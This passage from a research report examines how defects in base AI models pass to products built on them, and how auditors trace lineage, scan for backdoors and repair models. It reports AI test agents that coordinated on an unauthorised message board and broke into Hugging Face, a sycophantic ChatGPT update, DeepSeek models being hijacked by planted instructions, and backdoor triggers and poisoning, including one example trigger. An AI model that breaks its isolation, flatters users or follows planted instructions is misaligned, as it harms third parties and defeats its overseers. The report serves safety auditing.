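Rounding can undo a repair that consists of many small changes. Suppose the weights in one layer run from −0.5 to 0.5. An 8-bit copy divides this range into about 255 steps, each roughly 0.004 wide. If the repair moved a typical weight by 0.0004, about nine in ten weights would round to the same value as before the repair, and the rest would change by a whole step. The average change would still be right, but the rounding errors could overwhelm a finely balanced correction. Rager and colleagues did not establish whether this happened.

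Whatever the mechanism, the restriction must have survived in some form in a model that had passed its developer's tests. Quantised models are very common on Hugging Face, so this danger can arise in ordinary use. But compression doesn't always bring refusals back. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes other groups that used weight editing or compression to find and remove the weights most closely tied to the censorship. Those groups report that their models answer sensitive questions and keep most of their performance on standard tests.

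### Japanese models built on Qwen

Ito and Takaguchi checked whether political restrictions in Chinese models carry over to models that other companies build on them. They identified 19 models that six companies in Japan had built on Qwen or DeepSeek models and released by the end of July 2025. Together, these models had 133,504 downloads. Some are registered as "domestic base models" in projects organised by Japanese government bodies, a label that could easily hide their Chinese origin from buyers.

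Ito and Takaguchi tested four models based on Qwen, from three of the companies, and withheld the models' names. They asked 300 questions in Chinese from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published, then searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot answer".

| Models | Answers with a refusal or reservation |
|---|---|
| Nine Qwen models | 29.7% to 67.0% |
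| Japanese models A and B | 0% |
| Japanese model C | 11.0% |
| Japanese model D | 35.7% |
| Three of the four Llama models | 0% to 1.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 21.3% |

The refusal rates alone are weak evidence, because many of the questions are requests for help with something dubious, such as spreading false information to win support for Uyghur independence. A safety-trained model from any country might refuse them. Llama 2 13B refused more often than model C.

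The models' answers are more convincing evidence of inheritance. When asked about organising divisive activity in Taiwan, model C cited the Chinese constitution and called Taiwan "an inseparable part of China". Model D called the Uyghur independence movement illegal and violent. A Japanese company is unlikely to have trained its model to answer this way deliberately, and Japanese training text is unlikely to be the source. However, nobody has applied the same Japanese training to a different base model, and without the names, C and D can't be compared with the specific models they came from. The evidence is strong, but it only shows that the answers were probably inherited.

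Models A and B largely lost the restrictions. A keyword search could miss an answer that recited the official position without refusing, but Ito and Takaguchi also read the answers and confirmed that much of the political character had gone. According to public information, all four models had undergone continued pretraining on Japanese text, so it is unclear why C and D did not largely lose the restrictions too.

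Alibaba is unlikely to repair the base, because Chinese law requires the behaviour. Switching to another Chinese developer's model may not help either. NIST, the US government's standards agency, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from a different company, repeated about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, and 7% in English. A later version of R1 repeated about the same share in Chinese. The most obvious common cause is the law, which would produce similar restrictions in models that share no weights. A developer who tested Kimi only in English would see little of the problem.

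### DeepSeek's weak defences

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested how well DeepSeek's models resist attack. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, gives results for R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested. Under a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

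The announcement also promotes American AI, quoting the Commerce Secretary's claim that it "dominates", so an independent replication would be welcome. But the gaps are very large. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, so many people may be exposed.

CAISI tested DeepSeek's own models, not products that other companies had built on them. Those products probably inherited some of the models' weaknesses, since Tan and colleagues found that jailbreaks that worked on a model worked especially well on its descendants. The extent is unknown, because a developer may have added safety training or put a filter in front of the model. Later models may be better, though a product that still runs on an older copy does not benefit from them. In another evaluation, NIST found GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaking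 than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

### Abusive images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public dataset of links to billions of captioned web images, compiled by the nonprofit LAION to train AI models. In December 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that the dataset included known images of child sexual abuse. Fortune (2023) reported more than 3,200 suspected images. The Observatory worked with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and other charities to identify the images, verify more than a thousand of them, and report the links to the police.

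According to a second article in Fortune (2023), David Thiel, the report's author, started work that September after another researcher saw suspicious keywords in a public dataset and alerted him. LAION said that it had "rigorous filters" for illegal content. Thiel's impression was that the people who built the dataset were enthusiasts with little experience of such safeguards.

Hendrix (2023), who interviewed Thiel, names Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, among the systems trained on the dataset. The Decoder also lists Google's Imagen and Parti. These models shared a dataset rather than a base model, but anyone who adapted Stable Diffusion started from weights already trained on that dataset.

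The images' effect on the models is much harder to show. Image generators can produce abusive pictures of children, and researchers had previously thought that they did so by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from innocent photographs of children. A generator trained on everything except the abusive images might therefore have had much the same ability. The suspected images made up less than one in a million of the dataset. Even so small a share could matter, since Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in a language model, but those documents all taught one simple response to a trigger. Hendrix reports only a concern that the images may have contributed to what the generators can do. The models probably learned from the images, and in that sense inherited the defect, but the size of the effect is unknown.

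LAION took the dataset offline and released it again in 2024 with thousands of links removed, as 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reported. Models trained on the new version will not learn from those images, but the removal did not change Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had already trained on the old version, or the models people had made from it.

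### Goblins in OpenAI's models

OpenAI traced a far less serious case in unusual detail. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures so often. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. When OpenAI investigated users' complaints that the model was overfamiliar, a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked for them to be included.

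OpenAI found the cause only after the habit of mentioning goblins got worse in GPT-5.4. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy answers as in others. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem.

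OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt included the Nerdy instructions. But during training, mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them.

GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in public use, yet it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples and found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins, along with an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A likely explanation is that OpenAI fine-tuned the new model on text from older ones. Someone reading that text could have noticed the pattern, unlike the hidden traits passed on in the experiments with lists of numbers.

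OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause of the habit, so the new model may have learned the habit directly from the same reward rather than inheriting it. Telling these routes apart would require training GPT-5.5 again without one of them, so inheritance is only probable.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the prompt in Codex, its programming tool. The instruction suppressed the habit without removing it from the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove the instruction, after which the model can talk about goblins again.

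### A sycophantic update to ChatGPT

Between 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

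The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of the ones used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well, which is unsurprising because people tend to like being flattered. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the model anyway because users liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision.

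By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began rolling back to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The fault was in a model that OpenAI ran centrally, so it affected all users of that one service. OpenAI's account gives no sign that the fault passed to another model. Central control also allowed OpenAI to deliver the update to so many people in two days and the repair in one day.

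### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. On its face this looks like a correlated failure, with hundreds of copies of a model failing in the same way.

The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. A few agents may therefore have started the attack and recruited the rest. A shared base may have made them easier to recruit, but the incident cannot show that. If 700 isolated agents had each attacked Hugging Face, that would be strong evidence that copies of one model fail alike. Testing this would require running many copies that really were isolated and counting how many attacked. The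 case belongs under none of the three labels.

### Why the cases cannot give a rate

The number of these cases does not show that most defects survive adaptation, partly because of how each one was discovered.

| Case | Label | How people found it | Did a repair reach the systems already affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's refusals in distilled and retrained models | Demonstrated inheritance | Researchers searched for forbidden subjects | Yes in Perplexity's service; elsewhere it depends on each developer |
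| Political answers in Japanese models | Probable inheritance | Researchers used a Chinese test set | No repair of the base; two of four models had largely lost the behaviour |
| DeepSeek's weak defences | Probable inheritance | A US government evaluation | Unknown |
| Abusive images in LAION-5B | Probable inheritance | A tip from a researcher | Only the dataset, not the models already trained |
| Goblins | Probable inheritance | Users and staff noticed them | Not GPT-5.5's weights; a prompt suppressed them |
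| Sycophantic GPT-4o | One service failing for all its users | User feedback and monitoring | Yes, within about a day |

Each of these cases came to light because somebody noticed a fault and then looked for its source. When adaptation removes a defect, there is usually no fault to notice, so a company whose fine-tuning happened to erase a bias in the base model may never learn that the bias was there.

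Differences in reporting can make inherited flaws look more common than they are. Suppose 1,000 companies each adapt a flawed base model, and the flaw survives in 100 of the resulting products. If someone publishes a report on 5% of those 100 and 0.1% of the other 900, there will be on average 5 reports of survival and 0.9 of removal. About 85% of the published cases would then show inheritance, although the true rate is 10%.

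Ito and Takaguchi are a partial exception, because they reported both the two models that lost the restrictions and the two that kept them. But even if the four had been a random sample, two out of four would be compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 93%.

The published cases also miss some inherited failures. Outsiders can examine open weights, but they often cannot tell a restriction in a closed service's model from a filter around it. Companies that discover an inherited fault in their products may have good reasons not to disclose it, and an investigation into a model's references to goblins is probably easier to publish than one into leaked customer data. Political attention also affects which failures are found. CAISI evaluates Chinese models because a presidential plan directs it to, and no one is making a comparable effort to find American assumptions in products built on Llama.

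Faults that every model shares are especially easy to miss, because people usually recognise a defect when they see another model behave better. Naseh and colleagues excluded any prompt that one of their three comparison models flagged as harmful, because they wanted to isolate behaviour peculiar to R1. That is sensible for studying R1, but it means that their results could not include a refusal common to all four models.

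The documented cases give a minimum number of inherited failures but put no bounds on how often defects are inherited. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to choose a defect in a base model, test a random sample of the models adapted from it, and publish every result, including those where they did not find the defect.

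## Finding inherited defects

To find out whether a product has inherited a defect, an auditor has to identify the product's base model, test that model for the defect, and then check how much of the defect remains in the product. To identify the base model, the auditor can start with the supplier's records, if there are any. Some software companies supply a bill of materials, a list of every component in a program, so that customers can check whether they have a component found to be flawed. Two standards for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for an AI model's name, version, licence, training datasets and known limitations, and for the model it came from.

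The accuracy of a bill of materials depends on the supplier's knowledge and honesty. It can include a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the customer has the file the supplier listed, but it can't confirm the model's parent, because fine-tuning changes the hash completely. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) also criticises published lineages in general for relying on developers' own reports. Researchers have therefore developed tests for signs of parentage in the model itself.

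### Testing parentage from the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares two models' weights. Its test relies on the order of the hidden units in a layer being arbitrary. A hidden unit computes one of the intermediate numbers between a layer's input and its output, and swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change the model's answers. Two models that started from separate random weights therefore wouldn't be expected to have similar units in the same positions. A fine-tuned model and its base model would, because fine-tuning adjusts the units without reordering them.

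The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest match in the other and measures how well the pairing follows the original order. With only ten units, the pairing between two unrelated models would follow that order perfectly by chance once in 3.6 million comparisons. Real layers have thousands of units, which makes a perfect chance match far less likely.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. They could still recognise one of the models, Llemma, after further training on 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as in Llama 2's pretraining. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, came from Llama 2.

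A developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could shuffle its hidden units. To handle this, Zhu and colleagues' second test first matches the two models' units according to how they respond to inputs. It also works across different architectures, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 that Meta had used to make a smaller model. It doesn't give exact error probabilities, but its scores were close to zero for every related pair they tested and evenly spread for 141 unrelated pairs. Someone might also try to forge a model's parentage. *SELF* (2025) describes an attack that alters a Llama 2 model's weights to make them resemble those of an unrelated Qwen model.

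Weight tests of this kind can't detect distillation, because Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if one learned from the other's outputs. An auditor using such a test would correctly trace DeepSeek's distilled Llama models to Llama but miss R1, the source of their political refusals.

### Testing parentage from the answers

An auditor of a commercial product usually can't see the weights and has only its answers to work with. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test for this situation. They give the suspect model $g$ and the possible parent $f$ the same $T$ unfinished pieces of text and count how often both continue with the same token:

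$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j) = g(x_j)\big].$$

The test excludes prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue in the same way. Unrelated models still agree some of the time, so the test also compares $g$ with a set of control models. It identifies $f$ as the parent of $g$ only if $g$ agrees with $f$ significantly more than with every control.

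The table shows results for two collections of models from Hugging Face. Precision is the share of reported parents that were correct, and recall is the share of true parents that the test found.

| Prompts per model | Precision, 1 to 4 billion weights | Recall, 1 to 4 billion weights | Precision, under 1 billion weights | Recall, under 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
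| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Testing with more prompts identifies more parent models but also produces more false reports. This is unusual for a statistical test, where more data normally helps in every way. With many prompts, the test also detects weaker similarities, some of which come from similar training data rather than shared weights.

The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls, picked at random, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which were more varied. If the suspect is a medical model and all the controls are general ones, any other medical model may look like its parent.

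The test's accuracy also depends on how the auditor accesses the model. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) repeated the test on 56 models. When every model received plain text, a related pair would score higher than an unrelated one 98.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This fell to 55.6% when each model received prompts in its recommended format, which for chat models means adding conversation markers to the text. Commercial chat products generally add these markers themselves, so an auditor's results would probably be closer to the lower figure.

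The paper's own method, Stemma, uses multiple-choice questions instead. From 3,000 questions, it selects 40 to which the possible parent consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives. It then counts how often the model being tested gives the same wrong answers, with the options in several orders. In one example, the chat version of a Qwen model matched its base on 39 of the 40 questions, while a separately trained Qwen model matched on 10.

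This is also direct evidence that mistakes can survive post-training, although Stemma deliberately picks the ones most likely to persist. On 40 randomly chosen questions, including ones the base model got right, the chat version matched the base model's answer on 32 and the other model matched it on 21.

Stemma found 87.8% of related pairs at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. It did slightly better in a test with varied system prompts, retrieved documents and other features of finished products. But if few products use the base in question, most of its reports could be wrong. For example, if an auditor checks 1,000 products and 10 of them use a flawed base, Stemma would flag about 9 of those 10 and about 10 of the other 990. Its developers warn against using its scores as the only basis for an accusation. Like Nikolić and colleagues, they also assume that nobody is trying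 to evade the test.

Stemma also needs the base model's probabilities for each answer to choose its questions. An outsider can get these from a downloaded model but often not from a closed one.

Some models, such as merged ones, have several ancestors. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure that can identify more than one. It finds the candidate most similar to the suspect model and checks whether the similarity is greater than chance would explain. If so, it adds that candidate to the list of ancestors, removes it from the pool and starts again. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the procedure found both in 96% of cases and listed 2.1 models on average. Qiu and colleagues prove that it finds all the ancestors with a chosen probability, but only as the number of prompts grows without limit. It also can't identify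 an ancestor missing from the candidate pool.

Similarity alone doesn't show which of two models came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees* infers the order from the probabilities that models assign to known text. Fine-tuning raises the probabilities a model assigns to its training examples, an increase that its descendants inherit and its ancestors lack. The method identified the right parent 74% of the time when the testers had the actual fine-tuning examples, which outside auditors seldom have.

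An auditor may also need to know the exact version, since one release can have a flaw that the next does not. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports how well classifiers can use outputs to tell apart two models of the same family. One of its methods was right between 62% and 92% of the time, depending on the pair, where guessing would give 50%. For Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, both with 70 billion weights, it was right 72% of the time. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) distinguishes between identifying a model, its family and a deployed product, and adds that evidence that two models belong to the same family does not prove that one descends from the other.

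### How many tests are enough

Once the auditor knows the base, the simplest way to look for a defect is to try many inputs. If the defect appears on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ independent tests all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an auditor runs $n$ tests and sees no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. With 1,000 tests, the limit is 0.3%, which would still allow 3,000 failures in a service that handles a million requests a day. To rule out a defect that appears once in 10,000 inputs with the same confidence, the auditor needs about 30,000 tests.

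The tests must also resemble real use. If speakers of some dialect send 1% of the requests, a random sample of 30,000 requests contains only about 300 from them. Even if none of those fail, the group's failure rate could be as high as 1%.

A person or an automated checker also has to recognise each failure. If the checker detects only a fraction $s$ of failures, the limit becomes $3/(ns)$, so missing half of them doubles the number of tests required. At this scale the checker is usually another language model, and if it shares the tested model's blind spot, $s$ could be close to zero.

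Random testing is very unlikely to find a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers questions about capital cities. It normally gives the right answer even if the user suggests a wrong one, but if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with whatever the user suggested. An auditor who tried random pairs of words from a list of 50,000 would have a 1 in 2.5 billion chance of hitting the trigger on each try. A larger sample of real requests wouldn't help either, because users would hardly ever type the trigger.

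### What backdoor scanners find and miss

Scanners look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) exploits models' tendency to memorise training examples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner tries to extract poisoned examples from the model, looks for phrases that recur in them, and ranks these phrases by their effect on the model's output and internal attention. It needs no retraining and no knowledge of what the backdoor does. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models that had a backdoor for inserting insecure code. It is mainly for fixed triggers, so it may miss those that vary or depend on context.

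*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one such case, in which the backdoor's trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series such as Harry Potter, with no fixed phrase. To test the scanner's assumption that a model will reveal its trigger, the study had the model write 512 passages without a prompt. Only one passage was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated the backdoor. This tests only the scanner's first step, but the later steps can't work without the poisoned examples that step is meant to extract.

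In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion weights, for a broader comparison of detection methods. They assumed a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as a failure to refuse harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. The simplest method worked best. It added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the behaviour.

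The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But Hughes and colleagues had included the trigger in the list of candidates, which a real defender can't be sure of doing. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs, and testing every pair of those tokens on the same prompts would take 86 billion.

Three gradient-based methods that search for the trigger step by step never found it, and instead found jailbreaks unrelated to the backdoor. Jailbreaks also produce false leads in the simple search. In one small Qwen model that had learned to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another attack on the same base model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false leads by measuring how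 strongly each candidate suppressed the model's usual link between its weights and the behaviour in question.

They also found that some backdoored models' scores on a truthfulness test differed by up to 10 points from those of models with the same fine-tuning but no poisoning. Such a difference could warn of a backdoor, but someone who downloads a model rarely has an unpoisoned version to compare it with.

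Some backdoors activate on more than the attacker's intended trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained one on phrases referring to Joe Biden, and it also worked on other American politicians in up to 97% of cases, which makes it easier to find by accident. Another backdoor made models write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up. Searching for an odd word would not find it, but an auditor who asked about Musk might notice it at once.

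A backdoor may be easier to catch while it is operating. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work in which a simple classifier, using a model's internal activations, distinguished imminent misbehaviour from normal operation almost perfectly, without any information about the trigger. However, researchers had planted the behaviour in these models, and the monitor would need access to the activations of the product in use.

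A clean scan of the base model doesn't show that the product built on it is clean. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted was barely visible before fine-tuning, so an auditor should scan again afterwards. Scanners for hidden triggers also don't test for ordinary defects, such as a stereotype or poor medical knowledge. An auditor still has to find those by asking the model questions that would expose them.

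### From the base to the product

A system prompt, filters, fine-tuning, compression and a database of the company's documents may sit between the base model and the user. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that auditors mostly test either the model alone or the whole application as a black box, and so miss how the parts interact. They imagine an employee telling a company's mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a second classifies the case as a crisis. The language model, which might pass every test on its own, then writes a suitable reply to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report on somebody who was briefly stressed.

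A product can also hide a defect in its base. Suppose the base gives a dangerous answer to 2% of medical questions and a filter stops 90% of those. The product then fails on 0.2%, and an auditor who asks it 1,000 questions has a 14% chance of seeing no failure. The same 1,000 questions put to the base would produce about 20 failures. Testing the base is therefore more sensitive, and it shows the owner how often the product would fail if the filter stopped working. But it doesn't show how often patients get a dangerous answer from the product while the filter works.

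A product can have defects even if its base model doesn't. For example, the refusals removed from Perplexity's model came back in its compressed copy. Even for a single trait, the base model may be a poor guide to the product, as Steed and colleagues found with bias in RoBERTa.

The most informative approach is to run the same tests at each stage. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

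| Stage | Dangerous answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| Base model | 20 |
| After fine-tuning | 12 |
| After compression | 18 |
| With the system prompt | 9 |
| With the output filter | 1 |

Tests at each stage show that fine-tuning helped, compression undid most of the benefit, and the product now depends heavily on its filter. Someone who tested only the base model and the finished product would conclude that adaptation had almost solved the problem.

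These differences still don't show exactly what each component contributes, because one component's effect may depend on the others. For example, a system prompt might work on the full model but fail on the compressed one. Testing every combination of four changes requires 16 versions of the product, and running 30,000 tests on each would take 480,000 runs. Neumann and Singh compare such systems to a blended soup, in which it can be hard to tell which ingredient has spoiled the taste.

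Inherited defects are also hard to find in practice because different companies control different parts of the system. The developer of a closed base model can test it but doesn't see the customer's filter. The customer can't inspect the model's weights, and an outside auditor may have access to neither the filter nor the weights, so each depends on what the others disclose.

### Who has to tell whom

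The European Union's AI Act puts part of this duty into law. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models, roughly the Act's term for foundation models, to give companies that build on a model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations, and to keep that documentation up to date. The documentation must include the model's architecture, its intended tasks, and the type and origin of its training data.

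The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from this duty, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The exemption is understandable because these providers must publish the weights and basic information about the model anyway, but published weights don't include a list of known defects.

A company that modifies a model may become a provider itself. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Further training as heavy as Llemma's, at 37.5%, would exceed this threshold, but ordinary fine-tuning falls far below it. For example, fine-tuning on 10 million tokens takes about 1.5 million times less computing power than training the original on 15 trillion. A company that does this has no duty under Article 53 to document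 its version for the next developer, although other parts of the Act may apply to its product. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own modification.

The computing-power threshold is a reasonable way to spare small companies paperwork, but it is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's defects. Modifying a model with as few as ten examples can weaken its safety training.

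The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Companies vary widely in what they publish voluntarily. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a project led by academic researchers, scores major developers out of 100 on what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, the average was 40, down from 58 the year before, though part of the fall may be due to new questions and newly included companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Developers disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models. An auditor would want this information to guess where a defect came from and whom it affects. The index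 measures only public disclosure, and customers may get more information under contract.

Documentation describes what the provider already knows. When somebody else finds a flaw, a report has to reach the provider and then everyone else who uses the base model. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that AI is far behind software security in this respect. They propose a standard form for reporting flaws, programmes through which companies accept reports and protect researchers from legal action, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to all the companies it may concern. They consider this urgent partly because some jailbreaks work on several companies' models.

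The last proposal matters most for inherited defects. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a bank's chatbot. The bank would have to tell its software supplier, the supplier would have to tell the base model's developer, and the developer would have to tell its other customers. If each passes the report on 80% of the time, it reaches the other customers in only about half of cases. Any of them may also fix its own copy and see no reason to say more. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the authorities, but it doesn't explicitly require them to warn every company that uses the model.

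A central body could shorten the chain, but it would need to know which products use the base. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* points out that companies in an AI supply chain may depend on others whose identity they don't know, unlike the two parties to an ordinary supply contract. The developer of a hosted model has a list of customers and can repair the model before announcing the flaw. The developer of a downloaded model can reach unknown users only through a public notice, which attackers can also read. Jailbreaks found on a base tend to work on its descendants, so the notice could help attackers target products whose owners haven't yet seen it.

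## Repairing and containing inherited defects

A base model's developer can repair a defect in the model, or each product's owner can repair it in that product. Repairing the base model looks more efficient because one repair could serve every product built or rebuilt on the new version. But the repair, like a defect, has to survive adaptation.

### Filtering the pretraining data

The most thorough repair is to remove the text that would cause the defect from the pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon, using less dangerous facts about viruses and laboratory methods as a stand-in.

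O'Brien and colleagues' filter had two stages. A language model drew up a list of terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a simple search flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms. A small classifier could then read the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The two stages together took less than 1% of the computation used for training. For the main part of pretraining, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, 8.4% of the total.

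They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but scored no better than guessing on the stricter of two biology tests. (O'Brien and colleagues had to prepare these tests with care, because on the public version one could get 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers.)

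The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning meant to restore the missing knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues trained them on about 300 million tokens of the removed material, the resistance lasted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as in models with earlier safeguards.

In a test more relevant to inheritance, O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering training data with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal features whenever it processes dangerous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' dangerous knowledge. A base model repaired by circuit breaking could therefore pass every test at release, yet the defect could return when developers fine-tune the model on unrelated data.

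A model trained on filtered data can still use information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the biology questions, so a product that searches the web could recover much of the missing knowledge. Circuit breaking reduced this problem, and the two methods worked better together than separately. But neither method, nor the two combined, withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

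Later work filtered single tokens instead of whole documents. A harmless document may contain one dangerous sentence, and a document filter has to keep or discard all of it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving what they learned about the rest of biology. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, although 1.8 billion weights is still small.

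Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model that had never learned about medicine could learn to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the model trained on data with medical tokens removed refused about twice as many medical questions as a model trained on unfiltered data, and it still answered ordinary requests. The model trained on data with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

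These successes all concern knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text did not consistently protect models against fine-tuning attacks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a fact about a virus comes from a few documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with anything from almost any text. If they are right, filtering probably won't reduce stereotypes much, since they are also spread thinly across the web.

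Filtering should work better against planted text, but the filter would have to be very good. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model. If a filter caught 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker would have to post about 25,000 to get that many through, which might be a nuisance but would not obviously stop them.

Filtering can also create a shared defect. A base model trained without text on dangerous biology may be worse for vaccine research, and every product built on it starts with the same gap. Discarding text may also do more harm as training computation grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters for general quality and projects that with enough computation, in some cases around $10^{30}$ operations, a model would do better if trained on raw web text than on filtered text.

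Filtering pretraining data can prevent defects only in the next base model. A developer who finds a defect after release has to pay for a new pretraining run or work with the existing weights.

### Changing a finished model

Corrective fine-tuning is the simplest way to repair a finished model. The developer trains the model on examples of the right behaviour, as Salman and colleagues did when they added yellow squares at random to the task images. Fine-tuning needs far less computation than pretraining, but it may not correct behaviour that the examples don't cover.

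Unlearning aims at the knowledge itself. RMU, one of the stronger methods, trains the model to produce meaningless internal features for text about the unwanted subject and to keep its old features for everything else. In simplified form, it minimises

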